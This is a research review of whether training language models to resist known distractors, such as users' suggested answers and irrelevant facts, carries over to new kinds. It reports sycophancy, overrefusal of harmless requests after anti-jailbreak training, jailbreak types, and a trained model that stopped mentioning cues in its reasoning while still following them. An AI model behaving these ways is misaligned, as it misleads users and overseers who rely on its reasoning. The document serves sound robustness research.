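# Does Training Against Known Distractors Generalize to Distractors Nobody Anticipated?

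## What is a distractor, and how can transfer to a new kind be measured?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, often receive text that a task doesn't require, such as an unrelated search result or a user's offhand guess. This text can change a model's answer when it should not. Developers counter this by training models on examples of misleading or irrelevant input. It is unclear whether this training also protects against kinds of input that nobody thought to include. This matters for AI safety because no developer can list in advance everything that might mislead a model.

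A school arithmetic problem gives a simple example. The task is to find Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will turn 20 in two years. Claire is 18, so Jessica is 24. Adding that Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica twenty years ago does not change the answer. The problem comes from GSM-IC, a dataset that Shi, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). They started with 100 problems that models of the time could already solve and made 58,052 new ones, each with one irrelevant sentence added. They generated these sentences from templates, varying the topic, the names and the size of the numbers.

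Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 95% of the 100 original problems when prompted to reason step by step, but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 problems with an extra sentence. If a problem counts as solved only when the model gets every version of it right, step-by-step prompting solved 6 of the 100, and the best of the plain prompting methods solved 18. Accuracy was 63.1% when the extra sentence was on the problem's topic, compared with 80.7% when it was about something unrelated, such as someone's shoe size. These models are old, but the weakness has persisted. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the prompt included unhelpful text written to resemble the question.

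### Distractors, cues and shortcuts

A *distractor* is any part of the input that should not change the right output but may change what the model does. This includes irrelevant text that happens to help. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models raise the probability of any word that has already appeared in the prompt, even one picked at random, often by a factor of 10 to 100. They also found that stray sentences could improve answers. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina, it leaned towards "love" and "football", but adding a sentence about Russian in Russia beforehand moved it towards Spanish. The added sentence contains no fact about Argentina, but it shows what kind of answer is expected, so one could argue that it is part of the question. Such borderline cases mostly don't arise in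 arithmetic, but anyone who builds a test from open-ended tasks has to decide what counts as irrelevant.

One kind of distractor is a *cue*, which *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) defines as text that points to one answer option without giving valid evidence for it. A user's guess or a claimed majority view can be a cue. But a doctor's guess at a diagnosis is evidence, and a model should use it. A guess is a pure distractor only if such guesses are right no more often than chance. Researchers can arrange this in an experiment, but real users' guesses rarely meet the condition.

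A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. A *core feature* bears on the right answer wherever the model is used. If a model has practised only on textbook problems in which every number matters, "use every number" is a shortcut, while the stated relations between the quantities are core features. When a problem includes an irrelevant number, the shortcut turns that number into a distractor. Shi and colleagues often saw a model use the number from an irrelevant sentence in its calculation. The rule "use every number" would produce this error, but whether the model had learned that rule is a guess.

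### What training can enforce

The ideal is easy to write down. Let X be the part of the input that bears on the task, B a distractor and Y the model's answer. Then

P(Y | X, B) = P(Y | X) for every distractor B.

In words, adding B leaves the probability of each possible answer where it was.

Training can approximate this. A developer collects some distractors, samples B from the collection, and penalises the model for any gap between the two sides of the equation. *Consistency training*, which trains a model to respond to a prompt with a distractor as it responds to the same prompt without it, works almost exactly this way. But the penalty applies only to the sampled distractors. If the collection contains only user guesses, a model that satisfies the equation for guesses gets a perfect training score even if it violates the equation for irrelevant facts. Its behaviour on irrelevant facts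 then depends on how the learning process generalises from guesses, which the training objective does not determine.

The equation also has unwanted solutions. For example, a model that answers D to every question satisfies it for every B. Gupta and colleagues found a milder version of this when they compared four kinds of consistency training. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, answered D on 54% of questions that contained no cue after one kind of training. A model with this habit appears to resist every cue that names another letter.

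### Three things the same training could teach

Suppose a developer trains a model on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and rewards the model for choosing the right one. The model could do well in training by learning any of at least three rules. It could learn to ignore irrelevant input in general. It could learn to ignore users' suggestions but stay as distractible as before by everything else. Or it could learn to oppose suggestions, treating "the user suggests B" as evidence against B. These rules lead to different answers only on inputs that the training left out.

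| Rule learned | Suggestion is wrong | Suggestion is right | Distractor of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore irrelevant input in general | Answers as if it were absent | Answers as if it were absent | Little effect |
| Ignore the listed kinds | Answers as if it were absent | Answers as if it were absent | Same effect as before training |
| Oppose the listed kinds | Avoids the suggested answer | Avoids the suggested answer, so accuracy falls below the level with no suggestion | Same effect as before, or over-correction if it also suggests an answer |

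If the user's suggestion is always wrong in badly made training data, a model can sensibly learn to oppose it, because it rules out one option. On a question with four options, a model with no idea of the answer can raise its chance of being right from one in four to one in three by eliminating the user's choice. The suggestion is then a shortcut in the strict sense, because it helps predict the answer in training but will mislead the model once users are sometimes right.

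Developers can remove this incentive by picking the suggested option at random. That option is then right as often as any other, so the model gains nothing by ruling it out. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) chose their cues this way for that reason in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), Pandey paired users' wrong opinions with right ones in training so that the model would not end up always disagreeing. By contrast, Irpan, Turner and colleagues built training pairs for *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) in which the user always preferred an incorrect answer.

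Experiments with right suggestions show that training a model only to resist persuasion can make it less likely to accept right answers. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on dialogues in which one model argues with another. Before this training, Llama-3.1-70B switched from a wrong answer to the right one in 61.5% of cases when its partner argued for the right one. After training only to resist, it switched in 13.7%. After training on a balance of good and bad persuasion, it switched in 68.7%, and its resistance to wrong answers rose from 54.5% to 80.4%. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), three models fine-tuned to disagree with incorrect prompts accepted 27% to 47% of users' valid corrections. The same models accepted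 61% to 75% when the researchers merely prompted them to think step by step.

These figures do not establish whether the models learned to oppose the user or only to ignore the user, because in both tests the model starts from a wrong answer and would keep it either way. To tell the two apart, the user has to suggest the right answer to a question that the model already answers correctly. A model that ignores the user would keep its answer, while one that opposes the user would move away from it. There is at least a hint of opposition in the debates that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran, where the model trained only to resist disagreed with its partner every time and sometimes refused to answer at all.

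### Four steps of novelty

"New" can mean several things when researchers test a trained model on new distractors. It helps to separate four steps.

1. **New wording.** The user makes the same kind of suggestion in other words.
2. **New content.** The distractor is of the same kind, with different questions, documents or facts.
3. **New category.** Training used suggestions from the user, and the test uses an irrelevant fact or a false record of the model's own earlier answer.
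4. **New mechanism.** The distractor acts on the model in another way. A suggestion names an answer, for example, while a change in the order of the options adds no text at all.

Many papers say that a method "generalizes" after testing only the first two. The term "held-out" is just as loose. Gupta and colleagues traced one result from the paper that introduced consistency training on attention patterns to this ambiguity. The score measured how much more often a model chose an answer because a cue named it. Training cut a Llama model's score from about 18 percentage points to under 1 on a "held-out" test that used new questions but the same cue templates as the training data. When Gupta and colleagues trained the model on data that did not contain those templates verbatim, its score on the same test was about 6 points. That is still a large improvement, but the near-zero figure measured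 transfer to new content, not to a new category. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning* also applies the label "out-of-distribution" to very different tests. One changes the user's challenge to an answer from one phrase to a near-synonym. Another trains on one type of sycophancy and tests on a second.

The four steps are not a reliable scale of difficulty. Gupta and colleagues always placed the training cue before the question, and the trained models handled new wordings in that position almost as well as familiar ones. But when a familiar cue was moved to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the model's tendency to follow wrong cues, compared with around nine tenths in the trained position. Position mattered more than wording, although a change of position does not fit neatly into any of the four steps.

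It is also hard to tell whether a new category of distractor works through a new mechanism, because researchers sort distractors by how they look in the text. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied attention heads, the small model components that carry information from one part of a text to another, under four types of cue: a user's suggestion, a planted earlier answer, an irrelevant fact and a wrongly labelled example. In three models, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the answer changes that the cues had caused, across all four types. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. This suggests that the four types of cue worked largely through one mechanism in these models. However, the effect was spread over more heads in a fourth model, and the same heads played only a modest part outside multiple-choice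 questions.

The same work shows that a category of distractor is hard to hold out completely. Researchers can keep it out of fine-tuning, the comparatively small stage of training that they control, but usually not out of pretraining, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text full of guesses, bad arguments and wrong answers. The heads that carry cues already exist in models fresh from pretraining, and most of those models follow cues in plain text. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to make it follow cues in chat format as readily as a fully tuned model did.

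A cue that is new to fine-tuning is therefore probably not new to the model. Training against one cue may weaken the effect of others by suppressing a pathway they share. This would protect against those other cues but give little reason to expect protection against a distractor that acts through a different pathway. Researchers can reduce overlap with the pretraining data by inventing distractors it is unlikely to contain, such as long strings of made-up words. They cannot rule out overlap without searching that data, which developers seldom release.

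### Designing a fair test

A fair test starts by keeping whole categories of distractors out of training. Chua and colleagues established this approach by training on one kind of cue and testing on eight others. Several other precautions are equally important.

One is a *control*, a model given the same amount of further training without distractors. Any further training can change how easily a model gives way to distractors. In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, the original Gemma model switched from a right answer to the wrong one suggested by a cue on 49% of the questions it knew. Consistency training on the model's output text lowered this to 12%, but a control trained on the model's own answers, with no cues in the prompts, lowered it to 24%. Two thirds of the apparent benefit therefore came from training without cues. On Llama-3.1-8B, the control followed cues slightly more than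 the original model did, so comparing only with the original model would have understated the benefit.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason why this happens. How often a model changes its answer depends on both how far a user's claim moves it and how firmly it held the answer to begin with. Further training can make a model more confident without making it less responsive to the user, and it will then change fewer answers. Measuring the shift in probability as well as the final answer helps distinguish higher confidence from lower responsiveness.

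Tests should also include cues that point to the right answer. Many do not. For example, all six types of cue in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), by Imran, Gupta and colleagues, point to wrong answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separately counts changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right after a user objects. When Gupta and colleagues measured both directions, right cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones under all four training methods. They regard this as a defect, because a good fix should preserve help from right cues. By the equation above, this is a success, because a model that ignores cues cannot benefit from them either. The two views differ on whether a user's suggestion is a distractor, which depends on who the users are.

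Measuring accuracy with no distractor present can show whether a model seems resistant only because it has become less accurate overall. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues challenged models with a sceptical "Are you sure?" after each answer. The original Llama-3.1-70B lost 33 points of accuracy, while the version trained only to resist lost 0.4 points. But that version's accuracy before the challenge had already dropped from 73% to 44%, and in some training runs the model had learned to refuse to answer.

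Average accuracy can mislead, because irrelevant text raises accuracy on some questions and lowers it on others. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the average accuracy of xAI's Grok 4.20 without reasoning rose by 0.1 points. Its accuracy fell by 21.4 points on the tenth of questions it handled worst, but gains on other questions cancelled the loss. OpenAI's gpt-5.5 was the steadiest of the models they ran without reasoning, though its worst tenth still lost 10 points. They therefore compute the change in accuracy on each question and average the absolute values. This average would be positive even without a distractor, because a model that answers the same question twenty times will not always give the same answer.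 To correct for this, they compare repeated answers to the clean question with one another and subtract the difference.

Finally, researchers should not tune on the held-out categories. If someone tries ten learning rates and keeps the one with the best held-out score, those categories have influenced the model and no longer represent unanticipated distractors. It is safer to choose settings using the training category and ordinary accuracy, then run the held-out test. Writing down predictions before the test makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result. Gupta and colleagues did this, and 14 of their 27 scored predictions held. Their prediction about which method would transfer best to new cue types was among those that failed.

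### The transfer ratio

A single number can summarise how much of the protection carries over. The *transfer ratio* is the improvement on held-out categories divided by the improvement on the training category, each net of the control. Let T be the rate at which distractors from the training category turn right answers into wrong ones, and H the average of that rate over the held-out categories. Write "original" for the model before any of this training, "trained" for the model trained on distractors and "control" for the control. Then

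transfer ratio = [(H original − H trained) − (H original − H control)] ÷ [(T original − T trained) − (T original − T control)].

The original rates cancel, which leaves

transfer ratio = (H control − H trained) ÷ (T control − T trained).

The following numbers are invented for illustration.

| Model | Training category (T) | Held-out categories (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 50% |
| Control | 50% | 40% |
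| Trained | 10% | 30% |

The trained model improves by 50 points on the training category and by 20 on the held-out categories. The control improves by 10 points on both. The net improvements are 40 and 10 points, so the transfer ratio is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Without the control, the ratio would have been 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40.

A ratio near 0 is consistent with a model that learned to ignore only the kinds of distractor it was trained on. A ratio near 1 means that nearly all of the protection carried over to the held-out kinds. This is what we would expect if the model learned to ignore distractors in general, but it could also happen if the trained and held-out kinds share one pathway inside the model. If the training helped on the kinds it covered, a negative ratio means that it made the model worse than the control on the held-out kinds.

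If training barely helps on the training category, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any value. An average over held-out categories may combine one large success with several failures, so results should be reported separately for each category. Categories also differ in how much improvement they allow. For example, a distractor that misleads the control on 14% of questions cannot yield a 40-point improvement. Dividing each net improvement by the rate at which the distractor misleads the control corrects for this. In the invented example, training removes 80% of the control's errors on the training category and 25% on the held-out ones, for a ratio of about 0.31. If every cue in the test is wrong, a model that rules out whatever the user suggests will score as well as one that ignores the suggestion, so the ratio means little without results for correct cues.

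## Does a model trained to resist one misleading cue resist others?

A model trained to resist one cue usually gets better at resisting some others, but the benefit varies widely between cues and is sometimes absent. In 2024, Chua and colleagues ran the first clear test. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist a user's suggested answer, then tested it on eight cues left out of training, ranging from irrelevant facts to the order of the answers. The model is long obsolete, but later researchers have reused the method and the cues.

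### Training on users' suggestions

The method, *bias-augmented consistency training*, does not need correct answers to train on. GPT-3.5 first answers a question with no cue in the prompt. The researchers then add a remark in which the user favours a randomly chosen option, and fine-tune the model to give its original response to the altered prompt. They train it to repeat that response even if it was wrong, because the aim is consistency.

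The training set had 10,000 of these pairs, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. The control was trained on the same mix, but without cues in the prompts. Every result is an average over eight training runs. Most test questions came from four datasets not used in training, so the test changed the questions as well as the cue.

Chua and colleagues measured how much more often a model picked a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it. GPT-3.5 picked that option 12.5% of the time with no cue and 35.5% of the time when the user suggested it, so the effect of the cue was 23 percentage points. Each ratio below is a cue's effect after training divided by its effect before. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 0 means the cue no longer has any effect. For "Are you sure?" and for answer order, the effect is how often the model changes its answer.

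| Cue | Effect before training (points) | Ratio, control | Ratio, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (training category) | 23 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Earlier example gives the same question a wrong answer | 36 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| "Are you sure?" after a right answer | 50 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Black square beside an option, as beside right answers in the examples | 52 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
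| Examples in which only good bets paid off | 34 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Wrong answer planted as the model's own | 33 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Further training without cues already brought the held-out average down to 0.88. Net of this control, the transfer ratio is

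(0.88 − 0.63) ÷ (0.72 − 0.14) = 0.25 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 0.43.

This version of the ratio counts each improvement as a share of the original effect. If improvements are counted in percentage points instead, the ratio is much higher, at 0.85, because the trained model beat the control by 11 points on the held-out cues (27 against 38) and by 13 points on users' suggestions (3 against 16). The two versions differ because the held-out cues had larger effects to begin with, so the lower figure is the better guide to how much of the protection carried over.

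### Which cues benefited

Results for individual cues vary widely around the average, and a cue's appearance does not predict how much its effect shrinks. A wrongly answered example and a planted answer both state an answer, much as a user's suggestion does, yet the effect of the wrong example fell to 0.29 of its original size and that of the planted answer only to 0.74. The black square states no answer, and its effect fell to 0.41, although more than half of that improvement also appeared in the control. Chua and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in these differences.

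Training may have made the model more likely to stick to any answer it seemed to have given already, which could explain part of the spread. Sticking to the earlier answer always counts as success in the "Are you sure?" test, because the researchers kept only cases where that answer was right, but it counts as failure when the answer was planted, because planted answers are always wrong. Training did help much more with "Are you sure?" than with planted answers, as this explanation would predict, but it is still a guess.

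Arguments for a wrong option had the strongest effect of any cue before training, and training barely reduced it. Chua and colleagues suspect that most of the other cues only draw the model towards an option, whereas an argument also supplies faulty reasoning that the model can copy.

Variety in the training data made a large difference. The full training set used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, added a negated version and varied where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. With only one version of the suggestion, the held-out average was 0.80 instead of 0.63. This was only 0.08 better than the control, so about two thirds of the benefit on other kinds of cue was lost. The number of examples mattered far less. With 2,000 cue examples in a much larger set of ordinary instructions, the held-out average was still 0.66. A developer who can anticipate only one kind of cue would do better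 to vary its wording than to collect more copies of it.

The training also made the model worse at tasks that require it to go along with an apparent mistake by the user, such as repeating a passage exactly, errors included. Accuracy on a set of these tasks fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The control's accuracy fell to 49.5%, so the cue training accounts for a little over half of the drop. Chua and colleagues think the model had begun to ignore instructions that looked misleading, which would also be a form of generalisation.

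### Making a cue worthless

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, tried to remove a model's reason for following a misleading cue. One of their concerns was AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' work. A judge that reads "most people prefer answer B" may give B a higher score regardless of its quality. Their method, *Epistemic Independence Training*, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward.

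1. Take a question with two options and add a made-up majority claim, such as "90% of people believe option X is better". The claim names the right option half of the time.
2. Have the model write eight responses.
3. Give each response 0.1 points for showing its reasoning in the required format and 1 point for a correct answer.
4. If the claim was wrong, add 0.5 points for the right answer and subtract 0.5 for following the claim. If the claim was right, subtract 0.3 for rejecting it and add nothing for agreeing.
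5. Make responses that scored above the average of the eight more likely, and those below it less likely.

The majority claim gives the model no information about the answer, because each question has two options and the claim is right half of the time, no more often than a blind guess. With ten options, a claim that was right half of the time would be strong evidence, and a sensible model would follow it.

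The totals show that Wang and colleagues are not quite right to argue that the best policy under this reward must ignore the claim entirely.

| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is wrong | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Claim is right | 1.1 | −0.2 |

The claim carries no information about the answer, but the reward still encourages an unsure model to choose against it. A model with no idea of the answer receives an average reward of 0.35 if it always follows the claim (1.1 half of the time and −0.4 the other half) and 0.70 if it always opposes the claim (1.6 half of the time and −0.2 the other half). More generally, a model maximises its reward by choosing the option that the claim names only when it is at least 61% sure that this option is right.

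There is little sign that Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, learned to lean away from claims on the trained cue. After training, it scored 84.4% on test questions with no claim, 91.9% when the claim was right and 83.3% when it was wrong, so if anything it still leaned slightly towards the claim.

Another copy of the model did learn to oppose majorities after the researchers trained it only on wrong claims, so that rejecting the claim was always correct. When a claim in the test was wrong, this model kept its original answer on 84.2% of questions, up from 63.6% before training. But when the claim was right, the figure fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. If the model had learned to ignore majorities, it would have become steadier in both cases. Wang and colleagues report that opposing the cue did even more damage when the cue was a claim of authority. The balanced version scored 80.0% with wrong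 claims and 89.7% with right ones.

Balancing the claims was not enough on its own, however. When the researchers kept the balanced claims but rewarded only accuracy, the results were indistinguishable from those of the untrained model. The explicit reward for resisting wrong claims seems to account for most of the effect. This does not fit well with the idea that a model will drop a cue once the cue stops being useful, because the claims were just as uninformative in the accuracy-only run.

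### How far the resistance carried over

Wang and colleagues trained only on majority claims, using questions in maths, physics, law and chemistry. They then tested other cues on 432 questions in biology, computer science, economics and health. The table gives the share of answers that Qwen3-4B kept when the prompt included a cue for the wrong option. It also covers three other ways of training on majority claims. *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches the model to imitate good responses to prompts that contain a claim. GroupDRO and IRM are older methods that train for behaviour that works across several groups of data, here questions with and without a claim.

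| Cue | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GroupDRO | IRM | Epistemic Independence Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim (training category) | 63.6% | 68.8% | 74.0% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| Irrelevant information | 40.6% | 71.1% | 77.1% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| Claim of authority | 68.5% | 68.8% | 72.3% | 74.7% | 72.9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from these figures and the results on answer order that the model learned to discount attempts in the text to influence it, but not to ignore irrelevant features in general. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks.

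The most striking result is the 39.1-point rise on irrelevant information, but most of it is not specific to the study's own method. Supervised fine-tuning achieved 78% of the same gain, GroupDRO 93% and IRM 97%. Something all four methods share probably produced most of the improvement, perhaps practice with majority claims or practice with two-option questions. A control trained the same way on questions without claims would show which, but the study has none. Without that control, nobody can calculate a proper transfer ratio either.

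The starting figure of 40.6% is also doubtful. For irrelevant information, the paper reports almost the same four scores for the original model on the validation questions as on the test questions, although the two sets cover different subjects and the scores for every other cue differ. This looks like a copying error. On the validation questions alone, the share of unchanged answers still rose a lot, from 40.6% to 70.3%. But 40.6% on two-option questions is lower than random guessing would produce, and the irrelevant information was remarks such as someone saying they enjoy cooking pasta. None of the printed examples names an option, so it is unclear how such a remark could point to the wrong one. On two other benchmarks, MedQA and HellaSwag, the original model kept over 90% of its answers when given irrelevant information, so training could add little.

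The 4.4-point gain on claims of authority is small enough to be due to chance. With 432 questions, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to +10 if the two models' answers were independent. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question might be more precise, but the paper does not give the results needed to do this. Three repeat training runs scored between 72.2% and 75.4%, so the gain does not depend on a lucky run. However, these runs were tested on the same questions, so they cannot show that the gain would hold on others.

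The accuracy results are less favourable. A false claim of authority lowered the model's accuracy from 77.0% to 73.1% before training, and from 84.4% to 75.6% afterwards. Training raised accuracy both with and without the claim, but the drop caused by the claim more than doubled, from 3.9 to 8.8 percentage points.

Results from outside the main test are stronger evidence that the training transfers to authority claims. On HellaSwag, the share of answers that survived a wrong claim of authority rose from 32.7% to 51.2%. When the researchers trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B by the same method, it rose from 32.8% to 59.8%, a larger gain than that model made on majority claims. Learning to resist majority claims therefore probably helps a model resist authority claims, though the benefit varies greatly between models and benchmarks. Of the two held-out cues, resistance to irrelevant information improved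 more on the main test, while resistance to authority improved more on the other benchmarks. This suggests that the ranking mainly reflects how much room each test left for improvement.

The cues also differed in where they appeared. Majority claims and irrelevant information both came after the answer options, while claims of authority sat inside the text of an option. On the main test, the gain was large for the cue that appeared in the same position as the training cue and small for authority, which appeared in a new one. Gupta and colleagues found that moving a familiar cue could undo most of the benefit of some kinds of consistency training, so position could explain part of this difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite the gain on authority as evidence against it, but on the main test that gain is too small to be strong evidence.

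### Google DeepMind's version

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* applied Chua and colleagues' method to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 frontier model from Google, and to several smaller Gemma models. Sycophancy here means adopting an answer because the user prefers it. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get help the model would refuse if asked directly, such as a request for drug synthesis presented as role-play.

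The researchers at Google DeepMind tried a second form of consistency training, which acts on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. The model reads a question with and without the cue, and training makes its activations on the two prompts more similar over the text that both share at the end. On sycophancy this worked about as well as training on responses. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 67.8% of questions before training, 79.5% after training on responses and 80.1% after training on activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0%, so it had less room to improve, and reached 89.2% after training on responses and 86.7% after training on activations.

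The test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions, but both sets of prompts contained users' suggestions, so these figures do not measure transfer to a new kind of cue.

The jailbreak experiments are harder to classify because the tests mixed kinds of jailbreak that the model had seen in training with kinds that it had not, and there are no separate figures for the unseen ones. The researchers trained on several kinds, including role-play, added strings of text and harmful requests buried in long lists of harmless ones. Training on responses cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one benchmark and from 47.2% to 8.4% on another. Unless the unseen kinds were a small part of the mix, success rates this low mean that training must have given some protection against them, but it is impossible to tell how much.

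The same model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful. On one benchmark, the share of these it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% after training. The researchers had left out the harmless examples that developers normally include to prevent this, and they expect that adding them would help. Even so, the model probably learned, in part, to refuse anything that resembled a jailbreak. This would help it resist new jailbreaks, but would also make it refuse innocent requests with similar wording.

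Irpan and colleagues did not train a model on sycophancy and test it on jailbreaks, or the reverse. That would have been a good test of whether consistency training teaches a general habit, because added text changes what the model does in both problems, but they otherwise look nothing alike. The method also assumes that the model behaves well when no cue is present. The researchers filtered their data to make sure of this, and later work has found that consistency training can entrench misalignment that a model already has.

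### Matching rates instead of responses

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* reports the later experiment most similar to the 2024 one. It trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, to resist one cue, an argument for a wrong option, and then tested them on five others: a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, a planted answer, black squares and wrongly answered examples. Both models had matched controls.

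The original method reduced the effect of the training cue in both Llama and GPT-OSS. In Llama, it also reduced the average effect of the held-out cues. In GPT-OSS, that average did not change reliably, mainly because the model became significantly more likely to follow planted answers, one of the held-out cues. Training had also done little to reduce GPT-3.5's tendency to follow planted answers.

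The paper's new method, rate matching, rewards only the final answer. Suppose that a model picks the cued option in 40% of its responses when the cue is present and in 5% when it is absent. Write p for the current rate with the cue and q for the rate without it, and let T be 1 if a response picks the cued option and 0 if not. The reward for each response is

−(p − q) × (T − p).

A response that picks the cued option gets −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other response gets −0.35 × −0.40 = +0.14. These rewards push the rate of picking the cued option down from 40%. They shrink to zero as the rate approaches 5%, so this method, unlike Epistemic Independence Training, does not reward the model for avoiding the cued option altogether.

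Rate matching was less effective than the original method on the training cue, but it reduced the average for the held-out cues in both models. It needed only 64 training questions, but it also needed 128 responses to each version of each question. When the researchers trained on two cues, arguments and wrongly answered examples, the two methods gave similar results on the remaining cues.

Two features of the test may have muted the results. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems, and no model in the study got more than about 18% right even without a cue. A model that does not know an answer can easily switch to another. The researchers also compared only one response to each version of a question, so some of the changes they counted would have happened without any cue.

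When a cue changes a model's answer, the model sometimes mentions the cue in its reasoning, which gives a human reader a chance to notice. After training on arguments with the original method, both models did this much less often, on average even for kinds of cue left out of the training. The controls showed no such drop. The target responses were written without a cue, so they never mention one, and the model learns to leave it out. In GPT-OSS, the drop in mentions carried over to new cues but the resistance did not, so a developer who judged that model by reading its reasoning would have thought the training had succeeded.

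Wang and colleagues found a different mismatch between words and behaviour in the model that had learned by imitation. In a sample of 50 responses, 89% used the language of independent thinking, such as phrases about not letting popular opinion influence it, but only 12% drew on relevant knowledge of the subject.

### Cues in the text and effects of order

All of the successful transfers so far involve added text. When a user suggests an answer, the model can learn to ignore that part of the prompt, and the same prompt without the suggestion supplies the training target. But every multiple-choice question lists its options in some order, so the effect of answer order is *structural*, meaning that there is no text to ignore and no neutral version to imitate.

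Chua and colleagues tested whether training GPT-3.5 to resist users' suggestions also made it less sensitive to the order of the answers it was judging. They asked it which of two responses was better, one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, and then swapped their order. Before training, GPT-3.5 changed its verdict 51% of the time. The version trained to resist users' suggestions did so 49% of the time and the control 48%, so the training did not reduce sensitivity to order compared with the control.

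The training also did not make answers more consistent when questions were reworded. Chua and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions, using slang, typos, changes of tone and sometimes added context. They measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which is 0 bits if a model always gives the same answer and 1.16 bits if it answers A seven times, B twice and C once. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.01 bits, while the trained model and the control both averaged 1.10, which is slightly worse. Improvement was possible, since GPT-4 averaged 0.76. A model that had learned to ignore irrelevant details should have done better.

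Wang and colleagues also report that resistance to majority claims did not extend to the effects of answer order, but their evidence is too weak to confirm this. When the right answer came second, the share of answers that stayed the same after the order was swapped fell from 38.6% to 36.4%. The paper does not state how many questions this covers, but the figures match 17 and 16 out of 44, a difference of one question. When the right answer came first, the share rose from 66.6% to 84.1%. Both shares rose on the validation questions. The abstract of the later conference version, *Treat Bias as Noise*, lists verbosity (a preference for longer answers) among the unseen biases and no longer lists position.

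Developers can train against answer-order bias if they know to include it. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025) describes a separate model that reviews an AI judge's verdicts, writes out how a bias may have affected them and prompts the judge to reconsider. Its training data has 500 examples for each of four biases: answer length, answer order, majority claims and emotional tone. Across eight setups, one version of the reviewer improved the judges' accuracy by 18.5% on average. But the test used the same four biases as the training data, so it does not show how the reviewer would handle a bias it wasn't trained on.

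Rate matching might also work, because it does not need a clean prompt. A developer could present the options in several orders and reward the model for choosing each option at the same rate in every order. Imran and colleagues designed the method for cases like this, but they left answer order out of their experiments because its scoring did not fit their other measures.

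## Does practice with irrelevant text help against new kinds of irrelevant text?

Much of the irrelevant text that reaches a model contains no suggested answer or instruction. It may be an unneeded fact in a maths problem, an unrelated document, an old conversation, or a passage that resembles the one the model needs. Practice with such text usually helps against text of the same kind. There is much less evidence on whether it helps against other kinds, and that evidence is mixed.

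The irrelevant text considered here suggests no answer for the model to oppose, so the question is simpler than it was for cues. The model learns either to pick out what the task needs or to recognise certain kinds of padding. Training on users' suggestions reduced the effect of irrelevant facts on GPT-3.5, but those facts pointed to a particular wrong option, so that result doesn't answer the question.

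### Surplus facts in arithmetic

GSM-IC adds only one irrelevant sentence to each problem, so it cannot test the effect of adding more. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSM-DC, a dataset in which a program controls the number of irrelevant facts. The program builds each problem in four steps.

1. Draw a graph in which each node is a quantity and an arrow between two nodes means that the second quantity depends on the first.
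2. Pick out the path of quantities that leads to the answer.
3. Add nodes that are not on the path. Some stand alone and others depend on quantities on the path, but no arrow leads from an added node back into the path, so the answer cannot change.
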